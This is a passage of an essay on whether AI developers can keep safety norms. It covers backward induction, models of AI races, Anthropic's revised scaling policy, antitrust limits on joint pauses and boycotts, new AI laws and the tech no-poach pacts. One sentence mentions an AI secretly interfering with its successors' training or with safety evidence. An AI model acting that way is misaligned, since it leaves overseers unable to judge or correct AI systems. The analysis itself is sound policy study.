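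## High stakes and the last round

The threat of suspending an agreement deters cheating only if the members expect to return to it. The threat does not work if everyone knows there will be no later round, or if one breach could gain a company so much that it would never need the agreement again.

### Why a known ending unravels cooperation

If two traders know that they will deal with each other exactly ten times, neither can be punished for cheating in the tenth deal, so both cheat in it. Since they will cheat in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, neither gains by being honest in the ninth, and they cheat then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the eighth deal and so on back to the first. Even two traders who knew they had exactly a thousand deals ahead, and who valued future gains as much as present ones (a discount factor of 1), would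 cheat from the start.

The argument requires both traders to know exactly which deal will be the last, and to know that the other knows. Suppose instead that each deal has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so d is 0.9. The traders can again expect ten deals, but there may always be another, so honesty can be more profitable than cheating. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

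Cooperation can also survive when players know which round is last, if they are slightly unsure about each other. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) models a game in which one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat. The other player is in fact calculating, but has a reason to hide it.

Suppose that T = 2 and L = 1, the chance is 10 per cent and 100 rounds remain. If the calculating player cheats an honest partner now, he gets 2 but gives himself away and earns nothing afterwards. If he imitates tit-for-tat, he can count on at least 3.8 in total, even if his partner cheats him in this round. He therefore keeps imitating it as long as more than 82 rounds remain. That number is the same whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000, so most rounds of a long game can be honest. The figure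 is also cautious, since in one of Kreps and colleagues' examples the formula allows for cheating in the last ten rounds when players should cheat only in the last one.

A suspicion that the other player sincerely likes cooperating is less reliable at sustaining cooperation. If both players have this suspicion, they can cooperate until near the end, but they may also cheat throughout. If only one has it, both are certain to cheat throughout.

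### What people do when they know the end

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 subjects. When a game had only two rounds, hardly anyone cooperated even in the first round. In games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose as people gained experience. In most versions, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. People learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then cheat, and with practice that round moved earlier, as backward induction predicts. But it moved so slowly that Embrey and colleagues had to use simulations to study the long run, and in the conditions most favourable to cooperation, some cooperation continued even in the long run.

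In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players changed partners after each game, and the payoffs were equivalent to T = 2 and L = 1. More than 80 per cent cooperated in the opening rounds on the first day. The first act of cheating in a game came earlier each day for about a week, after which its timing stayed steady.

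The reason seems to be that 36 of the 94 players almost never cheated first. They earned less than the others on every day but the first, and most said in a survey that they had deliberately resisted the temptation to cheat. Because so many behaved this way, the rest did better by cooperating until the last few rounds.

This is encouraging for trade between pairs, where a cheat hurts one partner, but less so for a norm that every member has to keep. If each of five companies had a 40 per cent chance of being as steadfast as those 36 people, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that all five were. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin, since the lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk can't show whether whalers cheated more as their industry declined.

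### A prize large enough to end the game

A company might also break a norm to win a lead that its rivals could never close. Suppose that cooperation is worth 1 a round and d is 0.9, so keeping the norm for good is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A company that breaks it gets 2 at once, and the others then stop cooperating. But the breach also has a chance h of winning a lasting lead worth W in today's terms. Keeping the norm pays only if

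10 ≥ 2 + hW, so hW ≤ 8 and W ≤ 8/h.

The norm can hold with a prize of up to 80 if the breach has a one in ten chance of winning the lead, but only up to 16 if the chance is one in two. Without a prize, keeping the norm would be worth five times as much as breaking it, so even a norm that looks very secure can fail when the winner might take the whole market.

The example assumes that the others will keep the norm forever if this company does. A company that expects a rival to break the norm soon will value cooperation at less than 10, so it has more reason to break the norm first. This is the anticipation Hobbes described. The example also ignores the chance that breaking the norm starts a race that someone else wins.

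Above all, it leaves out a catastrophe that the companies would share. Suppose that W is 40 and h is 0.5, so a breach is worth 22, but that it also has a chance c of causing a disaster that leaves the company with nothing. The company then does at least as well by keeping the norm if 10 ≥ (1 − c) × 22, which means c must be at least about 55 per cent. A company that cared only about its own profits would accept almost any smaller risk. If it counted the disaster as a loss of 100 rather than as zero, it would keep the norm once the risk reached about 10 per cent. The risk of a shared catastrophe therefore discourages breaches more when the company gives more weight to the harm to itself and everyone else.

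### Models of a race

A company that holds back may suffer the disaster anyway if a rival causes it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) analyses this problem with a simple model. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

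Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

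The model's formulas give these risks for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

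Information about rivals' capability raises the risk, because a team that knows its rivals are close behind knows it could lose its lead by being too cautious. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. With five teams and full information, halving e cuts the risk from 67 to 45 per cent.

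This may not count against embedded evaluators, because Armstrong and colleagues modelled knowledge of how capable rivals are, not how careful they are. Each team in their model also chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to a rival's carelessness. An evaluator could report that a company had completed its tests without revealing how strong its next model is. Under an agreement about pace, it would be harder to keep capability private, because capability is what the members have to check.

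The model's assumption about who suffers also matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in that model, a disaster harms every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which the risk falls on the developers who take it, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each company's capabilities advance at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. When the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profits grow at rate α when its own technology advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival's does.

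If the risk stays constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 20 per cent a year, β = 10 per cent and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 5 and 10 per cent a year.

- Below 5 per cent, the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because either would do better by racing.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
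- Above 10 per cent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to a safe pace is.

So two self-interested companies might race despite a 4 per cent annual risk of destroying their industry. Real companies might be more careful, because the model assumes they care about a disaster only for its effect on their profits. Faster safety research also helps. Raising g to 0.75 halves both thresholds.

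In the middle range, secrecy can prevent restraint. Suppose neither company can see what the other has built until it is released, and both discount the future at 15 per cent a year. A safe pace is then sustainable only if the delay between building and release is no more than about two years with a 6 per cent risk, or about eight years with an 8 per cent risk. These figures are only illustrative, but in this model, unlike the earlier one, knowing about a rival's capabilities makes restraint easier.

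*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, studies companies that can stop but never restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If each learns too slowly, both may carry on until disaster is certain. Learning faster doesn't always help, though, because a company that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first. And if each thinks the other is likely to be the kind of company that never stops, neither stops.

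These models mostly treat companies as good calculators. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies, choosing safe or unsafe development for at least five rounds. People who fell behind turned to unsafe development. If companies behave like this, those that are behind may be the most likely to break a norm.

### Does AI have a last round?

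An AI that could design its own successor might give one developer a lasting lead, because a lead of a few weeks could keep growing if each AI sped up the development of the next. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI development at an alarming pace. The Institute also said that AI could not yet develop its successor without human help.

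So far, leads have not lasted. The top position on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Anthropic considers acceleration dangerous if a model could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

This evidence counts against the last round having already come, but it is less useful for predicting whether it will. The 17 changes happened while people still did most of the work of improving AI. They also reflect only the models that outsiders could test, so a company's growing internal lead would not show up until it released a model.

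The norm can fail just because the companies believe a last round is coming. None of them knows when it will come, so backward induction doesn't apply directly, but the chance that any round could be the last still lowers the discount factor. Suppose each round lasts a year, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that some company wins for good and leaves the others with nothing. In the prize example, d falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the value of keeping the norm falls from 10 to about 3.6. The largest prize the norm can survive falls from 80 to about 16 when h is 0.1, and from 16 to about 3 when h is 0.5.

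A company may also see the last round coming before its rivals, because it can measure how much its own AI speeds up its research. It could then break the norm while the others still thought they had years left to punish it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. People in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagree about whether the company ever meant to pause while its rivals carried on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise.

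The policy's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

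In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is building a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

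Both conditions are hard to meet. When the top position changes every seven weeks, nobody has a significant lead for long. A single careless competitor also releases Anthropic from the second promise. The policy is therefore weakest when several companies are level and one of them is reckless, which is also when the race models predict the most danger. But Anthropic later postponed a training run without having promised to, so the policy's wording is not a complete guide to what the company does.

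In its June essay, the company said it expected to slow or pause its work if its leading rivals did so too and could prove it. Felstead contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A conditional promise can sustain cooperation better than an unconditional one, because it gives rivals a reason to hold back. Tit-for-tat works this way, but it starts by cooperating. If every company waits for proof that the others have stopped, none will stop. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

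### Harm that nobody can undo

A norm that fails once in a hundred times may work very well for stray cattle, because a failure costs somebody $100 worth of grass and the neighbours can settle up later. No later penalty can make up for a global catastrophe. If each of five AI companies independently had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 20 years would be 63 per cent.

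Some of these failures would be honest mistakes rather than breaches, since a company may misjudge its own system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome. If each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous step for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 41 per cent. The threat of punishment can make companies check more carefully, but it can't deter one that sincerely believes it is doing nothing wrong.

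Punishment can be dangerous too. When ranchers gossip about a careless neighbour, they don't put their own herds at risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies can keep to a safe pace by threatening to race if anyone breaks away. If they carry out the threat and face a 6 per cent annual risk of disaster, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 45 per cent.

Harm may also become irreversible before anyone notices it. One case in Anthropic's policy is an AI that secretly interferes with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The damage might appear only years later, when punishing the company would achieve little.

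Norms can still help if they apply to precautions rather than disasters. Other companies can punish a developer for skipping a test while there is still time to run it. Suppose companies skip a required test one time in a hundred, and a skipped test leads to catastrophe one time in a hundred. The risk of catastrophe is then one in 10,000 each time a test is due. If five companies each face ten such tests a year, the risk over 20 years is about 10 per cent, which is far better than 63 per cent, though few people would call it safe. This approach also depends on somebody noticing the skipped test before the model does harm, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records.

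## The law and force behind informal order

Ranchers, diamond dealers and AI developers all live under governments that punish theft and violence and will hear a lawsuit if talks fail. A follower of Hobbes can therefore object that these groups have never shown how well they could keep order by themselves. On this view, they can settle their own disputes because the state has already removed the worst dangers and everyone knows it will step in if they fail.

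### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979), the best-known account of how courts affect people who avoid them, is about divorce. It estimated that couples probably contested an issue in court in fewer than 10 per cent of American divorces. The other couples reached their own agreements about money and children, and judges usually approved them with little scrutiny. One study of Connecticut courts found that an uncontested hearing took four minutes on average.

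These couples still bargain with what a judge would order in mind. Suppose the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal that was worse for them than that. A father who wanted more time would have to offer something in return, such as money, while a mother who found full custody a burden might take less money to share it. The result a court would impose gives each parent what Mnookin and Kornhauser call bargaining chips.

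The same bargaining chips are worth less to some people than to others. If custody were decided by drawing straws, a parent who dreaded losing the child altogether might settle for much less than half the child's time to avoid the draw. The parent who can better afford a long fight also has an advantage.

Where courts enforce rights badly, separated parents rely on self-help. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe a father who could pay $25,000 in child support at once but prefers monthly instalments. The instalments turn a single exchange into a repeated game, in which he can stop paying if the mother keeps him from seeing the child, and she can make visits harder if he stops paying.

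Nobody knows how much the law affects such bargains. Mnookin and Kornhauser admitted that no existing theory let anyone confidently predict how a new rule would change settlements. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, still treats the question as open.

Ellickson thought neighbours in Shasta County weren't bargaining on the basis of their legal rights, since they followed the same norm in open and closed range, where those rights differed. Much more is at stake in a divorce, which may decide what happens to a family's house and children, so it is worth the couple's while to find out what a judge would do.

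Richman goes further in *Norms and Law*, holding that neither the law nor its shadow helped to keep order in Shasta County. This is too strong, even leaving aside the county supervisor's threat to close the range. Brigham quotes Ellickson's remark that longtime ranchers prided themselves on solving their own problems "except when they lose animals to rustlers". The law against stealing cattle mattered to neighbours even though the rule about who pays for a stray cow's damage made little difference to them. A rancher could leave a stray in a neighbour's herd until the next round-up partly because nobody doubted whose cow it was.

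The law can support a group's informal order in two ways. It can affect how members settle a particular kind of dispute, and it can protect the members and the property they are bargaining over. Ellickson has good evidence that the first effect was weak in Shasta County, but he could not study the county without the second.

### Order among outlaws

A real test would need a group whose members could gain a lot by cheating or attacking each other and could not call on a state to stop them. The merchants in Vietnam and Ghana in Richman's survey of private enforcement meet only part of this description. They had no reliable courts, so they dealt with people they knew and shared news of bad payers. In Accra, women who sold fish would scream at a bad payer who came into the market. But these merchants may still have had police to protect their stalls.

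Pirates come closer to keeping order without law, because they could not rely on a state that wanted to hang them to enforce their agreements. The economist Peter Leeson studied Anglo-American pirates of the early eighteenth century in *The Invisible Hook* (2009). A typical crew had around 80 members, all armed and most of them criminals. Before a voyage, they agreed on written articles that set out how to divide the plunder and how to punish theft and fighting. They elected their captain and could vote him out. To limit his power, they also elected a quartermaster, who shared out food and plunder and dealt with quarrels. Under Captain Bartholomew Roberts's articles, a pirate who cheated the crew could be marooned, and two men with a quarrel had to settle it ashore with sword and pistol.

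Only a few sets of articles survive, and much of the evidence comes from a popular book of 1724 whose author may have embellished it. If Leeson is broadly right, people can keep order without a state, even while defying one. But besides gossip and lost business, pirates relied on an officer with power over the rest and on rules backed by death or abandonment, so Hobbes could reply that each crew had set up a small sovereign of its own. Crews broke up more easily once their members had somewhere else to go. In 1717 the British king offered a pardon to pirates who surrendered, and hundreds accepted. In terms of the earlier model, the pardon raised u, the income available to someone who leaves.

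AI developers could not copy the pirates' methods, because the state that protects them from each other also forbids them to use force. They are left with the milder sanctions that worked in Shasta County and the diamond trade.

### How law can strengthen or weaken a norm

Law often makes private sanctions more effective. For example, courts enforced the New York diamond dealers' promise to arbitrate. Similarly, a contract that gives evaluators access to an AI company is more useful if they can sue when the company locks them out.

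But a legal penalty can also replace the feeling that some conduct is wrong. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in ten day-care centres in Haifa in their 2000 study *A Fine Is a Price*. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at these centres then roughly doubled, while it changed little at the other four. When the six centres later dropped the fine, parents kept coming late as often as they had under it.

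Perhaps the fine led parents to think of lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had previously feared some unknown penalty, and the fine taught them that the worst consequence was small. Either explanation would explain why lateness stayed high afterwards. A large enough fine would presumably have worked, so the danger is a penalty big enough to look like a price but too small to deter. This differs from the problem Dixit described, in which better courts weaken a norm because cheats can fall back on them.

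### When a boycott is illegal

Law can also forbid the sanction itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, however good the defendants' reasons were.

Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, explains that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated boycotts by competitors as illegal *per se*. In 1941 it ruled against a guild of fashion designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court held that even if copying were unlawful in every state, competitors could not combine to punish it themselves.

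Later decisions were more permissive. In 1985 the Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a member, unless it had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. In 1998 it said that the *per se* rule applied only to certain boycotts, and accepted that a benefit to competition might justify others.

A group may face antitrust liability even if its members never formally agreed to a boycott. The diamond club's by-laws don't tell members to shun a dealer who doesn't pay, but Richman points out that courts can infer an agreement when rivals all do something that would make no business sense for one of them alone, such as turning down a profitable deal with an expelled dealer. Courts also consider whether rivals share information, announce what they will do and follow standard practices, all of which help a group detect and punish cheats.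 The evidence an assessor would use to show that a norm exists could therefore also help prove a conspiracy in court.

A good cause may not protect a boycott from antitrust law. In 1949, when more than 80 per cent of the New York diamond club's members were refugees from the Nazis or relatives of their victims, the club resolved to post the names of members who dealt in German goods. The Justice Department sued the club and a smaller bourse in 1952. The club replied that the boycott expressed its members' horror at genocide, but it gave up its defence the following year. The court fined the two clubs $250, and the diamond club added a ban on restraints of trade to its by-laws.

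Richman argues that courts should apply the rule of reason to boycotts that punish cheating where public courts can't, and should allow them if no other private arrangement would work better. He would still have the government step in when members abuse this power. Before the club expelled Martin Rapaport, unnamed dealers had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that his price list amounted to price-fixing. The commission found no evidence of a conspiracy. Richman takes the affair as a warning that the power to discipline cheats can also be used to protect established dealers from an innovator.

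Suppose four AI companies agreed to stop selling computing power and model access to a fifth because it had skipped its safety tests. A court might see four competitors combining to cripple another, much as the fashion designers did. A company acting alone can usually refuse to deal with a rival, as Anthropic did when it cut off OpenAI in 2025, but one company's refusal does little harm to a large rival. The Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a careless member with less legal risk, but only because a company doesn't need the Forum to compete, which also means that expulsion would do little harm.

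### When a pause is illegal

An agreement to hold back could also break antitrust law. Competitors can raise prices by agreeing to produce less, just as they can by fixing prices, so courts usually treat such agreements as illegal *per se*. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development the same way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

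The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developer has made the capability safe. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
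|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint contract | Testing their models, warning each other and pausing | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings about one company can halt the rest | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that orders the pause | None, because they are complying with the law |

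Safety may not be an adequate defence. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who had no part in any sale. But losing could be expensive, because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. A pause that unlawfully cost customers $500 million could lead to damages of $1.5 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even when the federal government chooses not to.

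The developers could argue that courts should judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Courts sometimes apply that rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when rivals must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of the game. The argument from unfamiliarity suits a safety pause better, because AI companies can sell their products without pausing. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor using objective tests would strengthen the developers' case.

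Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes several ways to remove the doubt:

- **Amend the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives research ventures the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements to restrict output, but Congress could make an exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.
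- **Exempt the sharing of safety information.** A 2015 law on cybersecurity did this for information about cyber threats.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened a joint inquiry on the subject.
- **Ask in advance.** Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, which is known as a business review.

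A law requiring a pause would protect it better than any of these. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, but in June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which a few large firms could use to slow down together and charge more in the name of safety.

For now, antitrust law gives developers the most freedom when they act alone, which also requires the least trust. A company can delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November, without consulting anyone, but the legal risk grows if it asks another developer for a promise in return.

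### The law behind the developers in late 2026

Several governments now require developers to do some of what they once did voluntarily.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy, follow it and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
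| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety policy and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. If breaking a rule in California saved the developer a month in the race, it might treat the $1 million fine as a price, as the parents in Haifa seem to have treated theirs. But comparing fines understates California's power, since the state can also embarrass a company in court.

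The companies also face less specific pressure. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI developers, according to Reuters. The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it. The accord may still have influenced OpenAI's agreements with evaluators.

These laws mostly strengthen the norms of publishing and reporting, and do much less for the norm of holding back. A divorcing couple know that a judge will divide their property if they can't agree, but no American authority will set a pace for AI companies that can't agree on one. A company that wants to race loses nothing when talks fail. If the law set a strict limit that applied unless the companies agreed on an equally safe alternative, even that company would have a reason to negotiate.

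### When the state rewards the breach

A government can referee the race between AI developers, but it may also want them to break a norm, because it buys AI for its own use and worries about falling behind other countries. The kings of France similarly put the Champagne fairs at risk because they needed money for a war.

The clearest case came in early 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label can stop military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks breaking down. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

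OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out the same uses, though critics doubted that its wording was as strict. The two companies may also have disagreed about who should have the final say on which lawful operations a military may carry out. A military has some reason to object when a supplier decides this. Other developers could see that a company that held out might lose government business to a rival.

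The earlier model shows how much this can matter. Suppose keeping a restriction is worth 1 a year to a company, and dropping it brings in 1.5 once, after which the others stop cooperating. The company keeps the restriction if its discount factor, d, is at least 0.33. Now suppose a government contract raises the gain from dropping it to 4, and government penalties reduce the value of keeping it to 0.8 a year. The company then keeps the restriction only if 0.8/(1 − d) ≥ 4, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.8.

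Rivals can do little to offset this. If they jointly refused to deal with the company that took the contract, they would risk an antitrust case from the same government. Their employees have more freedom to back the company that held out, as many at Google and OpenAI did. But employees can't replace the lost revenue, and a government that thinks it is racing China may value the contract more than any company does.

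## Who gains from the developers' norms

A norm can be bad for the public even when every member of the group follows it. Whalers respected each other's claims to a whale while together they emptied one hunting ground after another. The people a norm harms often have no part in making or enforcing it, and may not know it exists.

Posner (1996) argues in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* that the norms of close-knit groups often fail even their own members, because they stop the group from getting the full benefit of cooperating. This may happen because members know different things, bargain strategically or cling to a moral tradition. Changing a norm also requires many people to change how they react, whereas a few legislators can rewrite a statute. Posner therefore thinks that legislatures and courts often make better rules.

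Harm to outsiders is a separate problem, which the view Posner criticises already excludes. Posner credits norms with responding to the people they govern, because everyone affected helps to make them by approving or disapproving. But people can shape norms this way only if the group's members have some reason to mind their disapproval.

### Merchant guilds

A merchant guild was an association of traders, usually from one town, with privileges granted by a ruler. It could discipline a member who cheated because he would lose those privileges if expelled. In a 2011 book, the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that guilds used the same power to keep out competitors and raise prices. They often excluded women, Jews and foreigners, and they gave rulers taxes and loans in return for exclusive rights. Customers paid more, and the people shut out lost a way to earn a living.

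Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast defended the guilds in 1994. They start with a ruler who is tempted to rob visiting merchants. If he robs only a few and they stay away afterwards, he loses little trade, but a guild can make all its members stay away. The German Hanse, a league of merchants and towns, imposed an embargo on Bruges in 1358 and returned two years later on better terms. In this account, monopoly profits helped guilds enforce embargoes, because a member who broke one could lose his share of the profits.

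Both accounts can be true of the same guild. The defence explains why merchants needed an organisation, but it doesn't show that customers had to pay monopoly prices to support one. *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective* (Ogilvie and Carus, 2014) distinguishes institutions whose rules apply to everyone from those that serve only some people. The counts of Champagne gave protection to merchants of many cities, so a ruler who wanted trade could provide security without giving one group a monopoly. An association of AI developers with the power to expel a reckless member could also use that power against a member that charged less than the others.

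### The pacts not to recruit each other's staff

The closest precedent comes from the developers' own industry and involved Google. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010) describes five pacts among Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, the earliest dating from 2005 or before. The companies agreed not to "cold call" each other's employees, or approach them when they had not applied for a job, though the pact between Google and Intuit bound only Google. The pacts covered every kind of job and had no end date, and the companies did not tell their employees about them.

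Fortune (2015) links the pacts to California's ban on non-compete clauses. The companies used a private norm to regain some of the control over engineers that state law denied them.

Emails in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, show how the pacts worked. In May 2005 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained that Adobe was recruiting his staff. Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, proposed a no-recruiting agreement that covered only senior employees. Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then be free to approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen immediately agreed to cover all employees.

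In 2006 Google abandoned plans for an engineering centre in Paris because Steve Jobs did not want it to hire several former Apple engineers. In 2007 a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee, and Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Google fired the recruiter within the hour to make a "public example", and Jobs forwarded the news to a colleague with a smiley face.

The pacts had several advantages that the developers' safety norms lack. Breaches were easy to detect, because people who receive offers talk about them. The companies' leaders also had close ties. Bill Campbell chaired Intuit's board, sat on Apple's and advised Google, while Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, sat on Google's board. Above all, a company that answered a breach by raiding the offender's staff would gain good engineers, so it needed no other reason to carry out the threat. A developer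 that wants to punish a rival for skipping a safety test has no sanction that would benefit it in the same way.

Some companies refused to join. The head of the phone maker Palm told Jobs that his proposal was wrong and probably illegal, even though Jobs had threatened a patent lawsuit. In 2008 an adviser to Google suggested seeking a truce with Facebook, now Meta, but Facebook refused. It kept hiring Google's staff, and in 2010 Google responded by raising all salaries by 10 per cent.

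Some executives knew that the pacts might be illegal. Schmidt wanted to tell competitors about Google's do-not-call list orally to avoid leaving a "paper trail". Otellini described his pact with Schmidt as a handshake that he did not want widely known.

The companies settled with the Justice Department in September 2010. The settlement banned such pacts for five years but gave the workers no money, so they brought their own lawsuit. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm paid $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected an offer of $324.5 million from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, and approved $415 million in 2015. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015) puts the number of workers at 64,466 and the combined payments at about 14 per cent of the plaintiffs' damages estimate. The $415 million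 settlement provided about $5,800 per worker, according to the ABA Journal.

*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) estimates that the no-poach pacts cut salaries at the colluding companies by 5.6 per cent. Gibson used salaries reported on the website Glassdoor to compare these companies with others before and after the Justice Department's investigation, which broke up the pacts in 2009. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at around $28,000 per affected worker over five years, and at least $3.1 billion in total.

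The lawsuit never reached trial, so no jury weighed the emails. Still, the case is good evidence that large technology companies can sustain an informal norm that harms outsiders for years. It is much weaker evidence that they could sustain one that benefits outsiders, because each company profited from the others' restraint.

### Sorting the developers' practices

An assessor can sort the developers' practices by asking who would gain if one company stopped following them.

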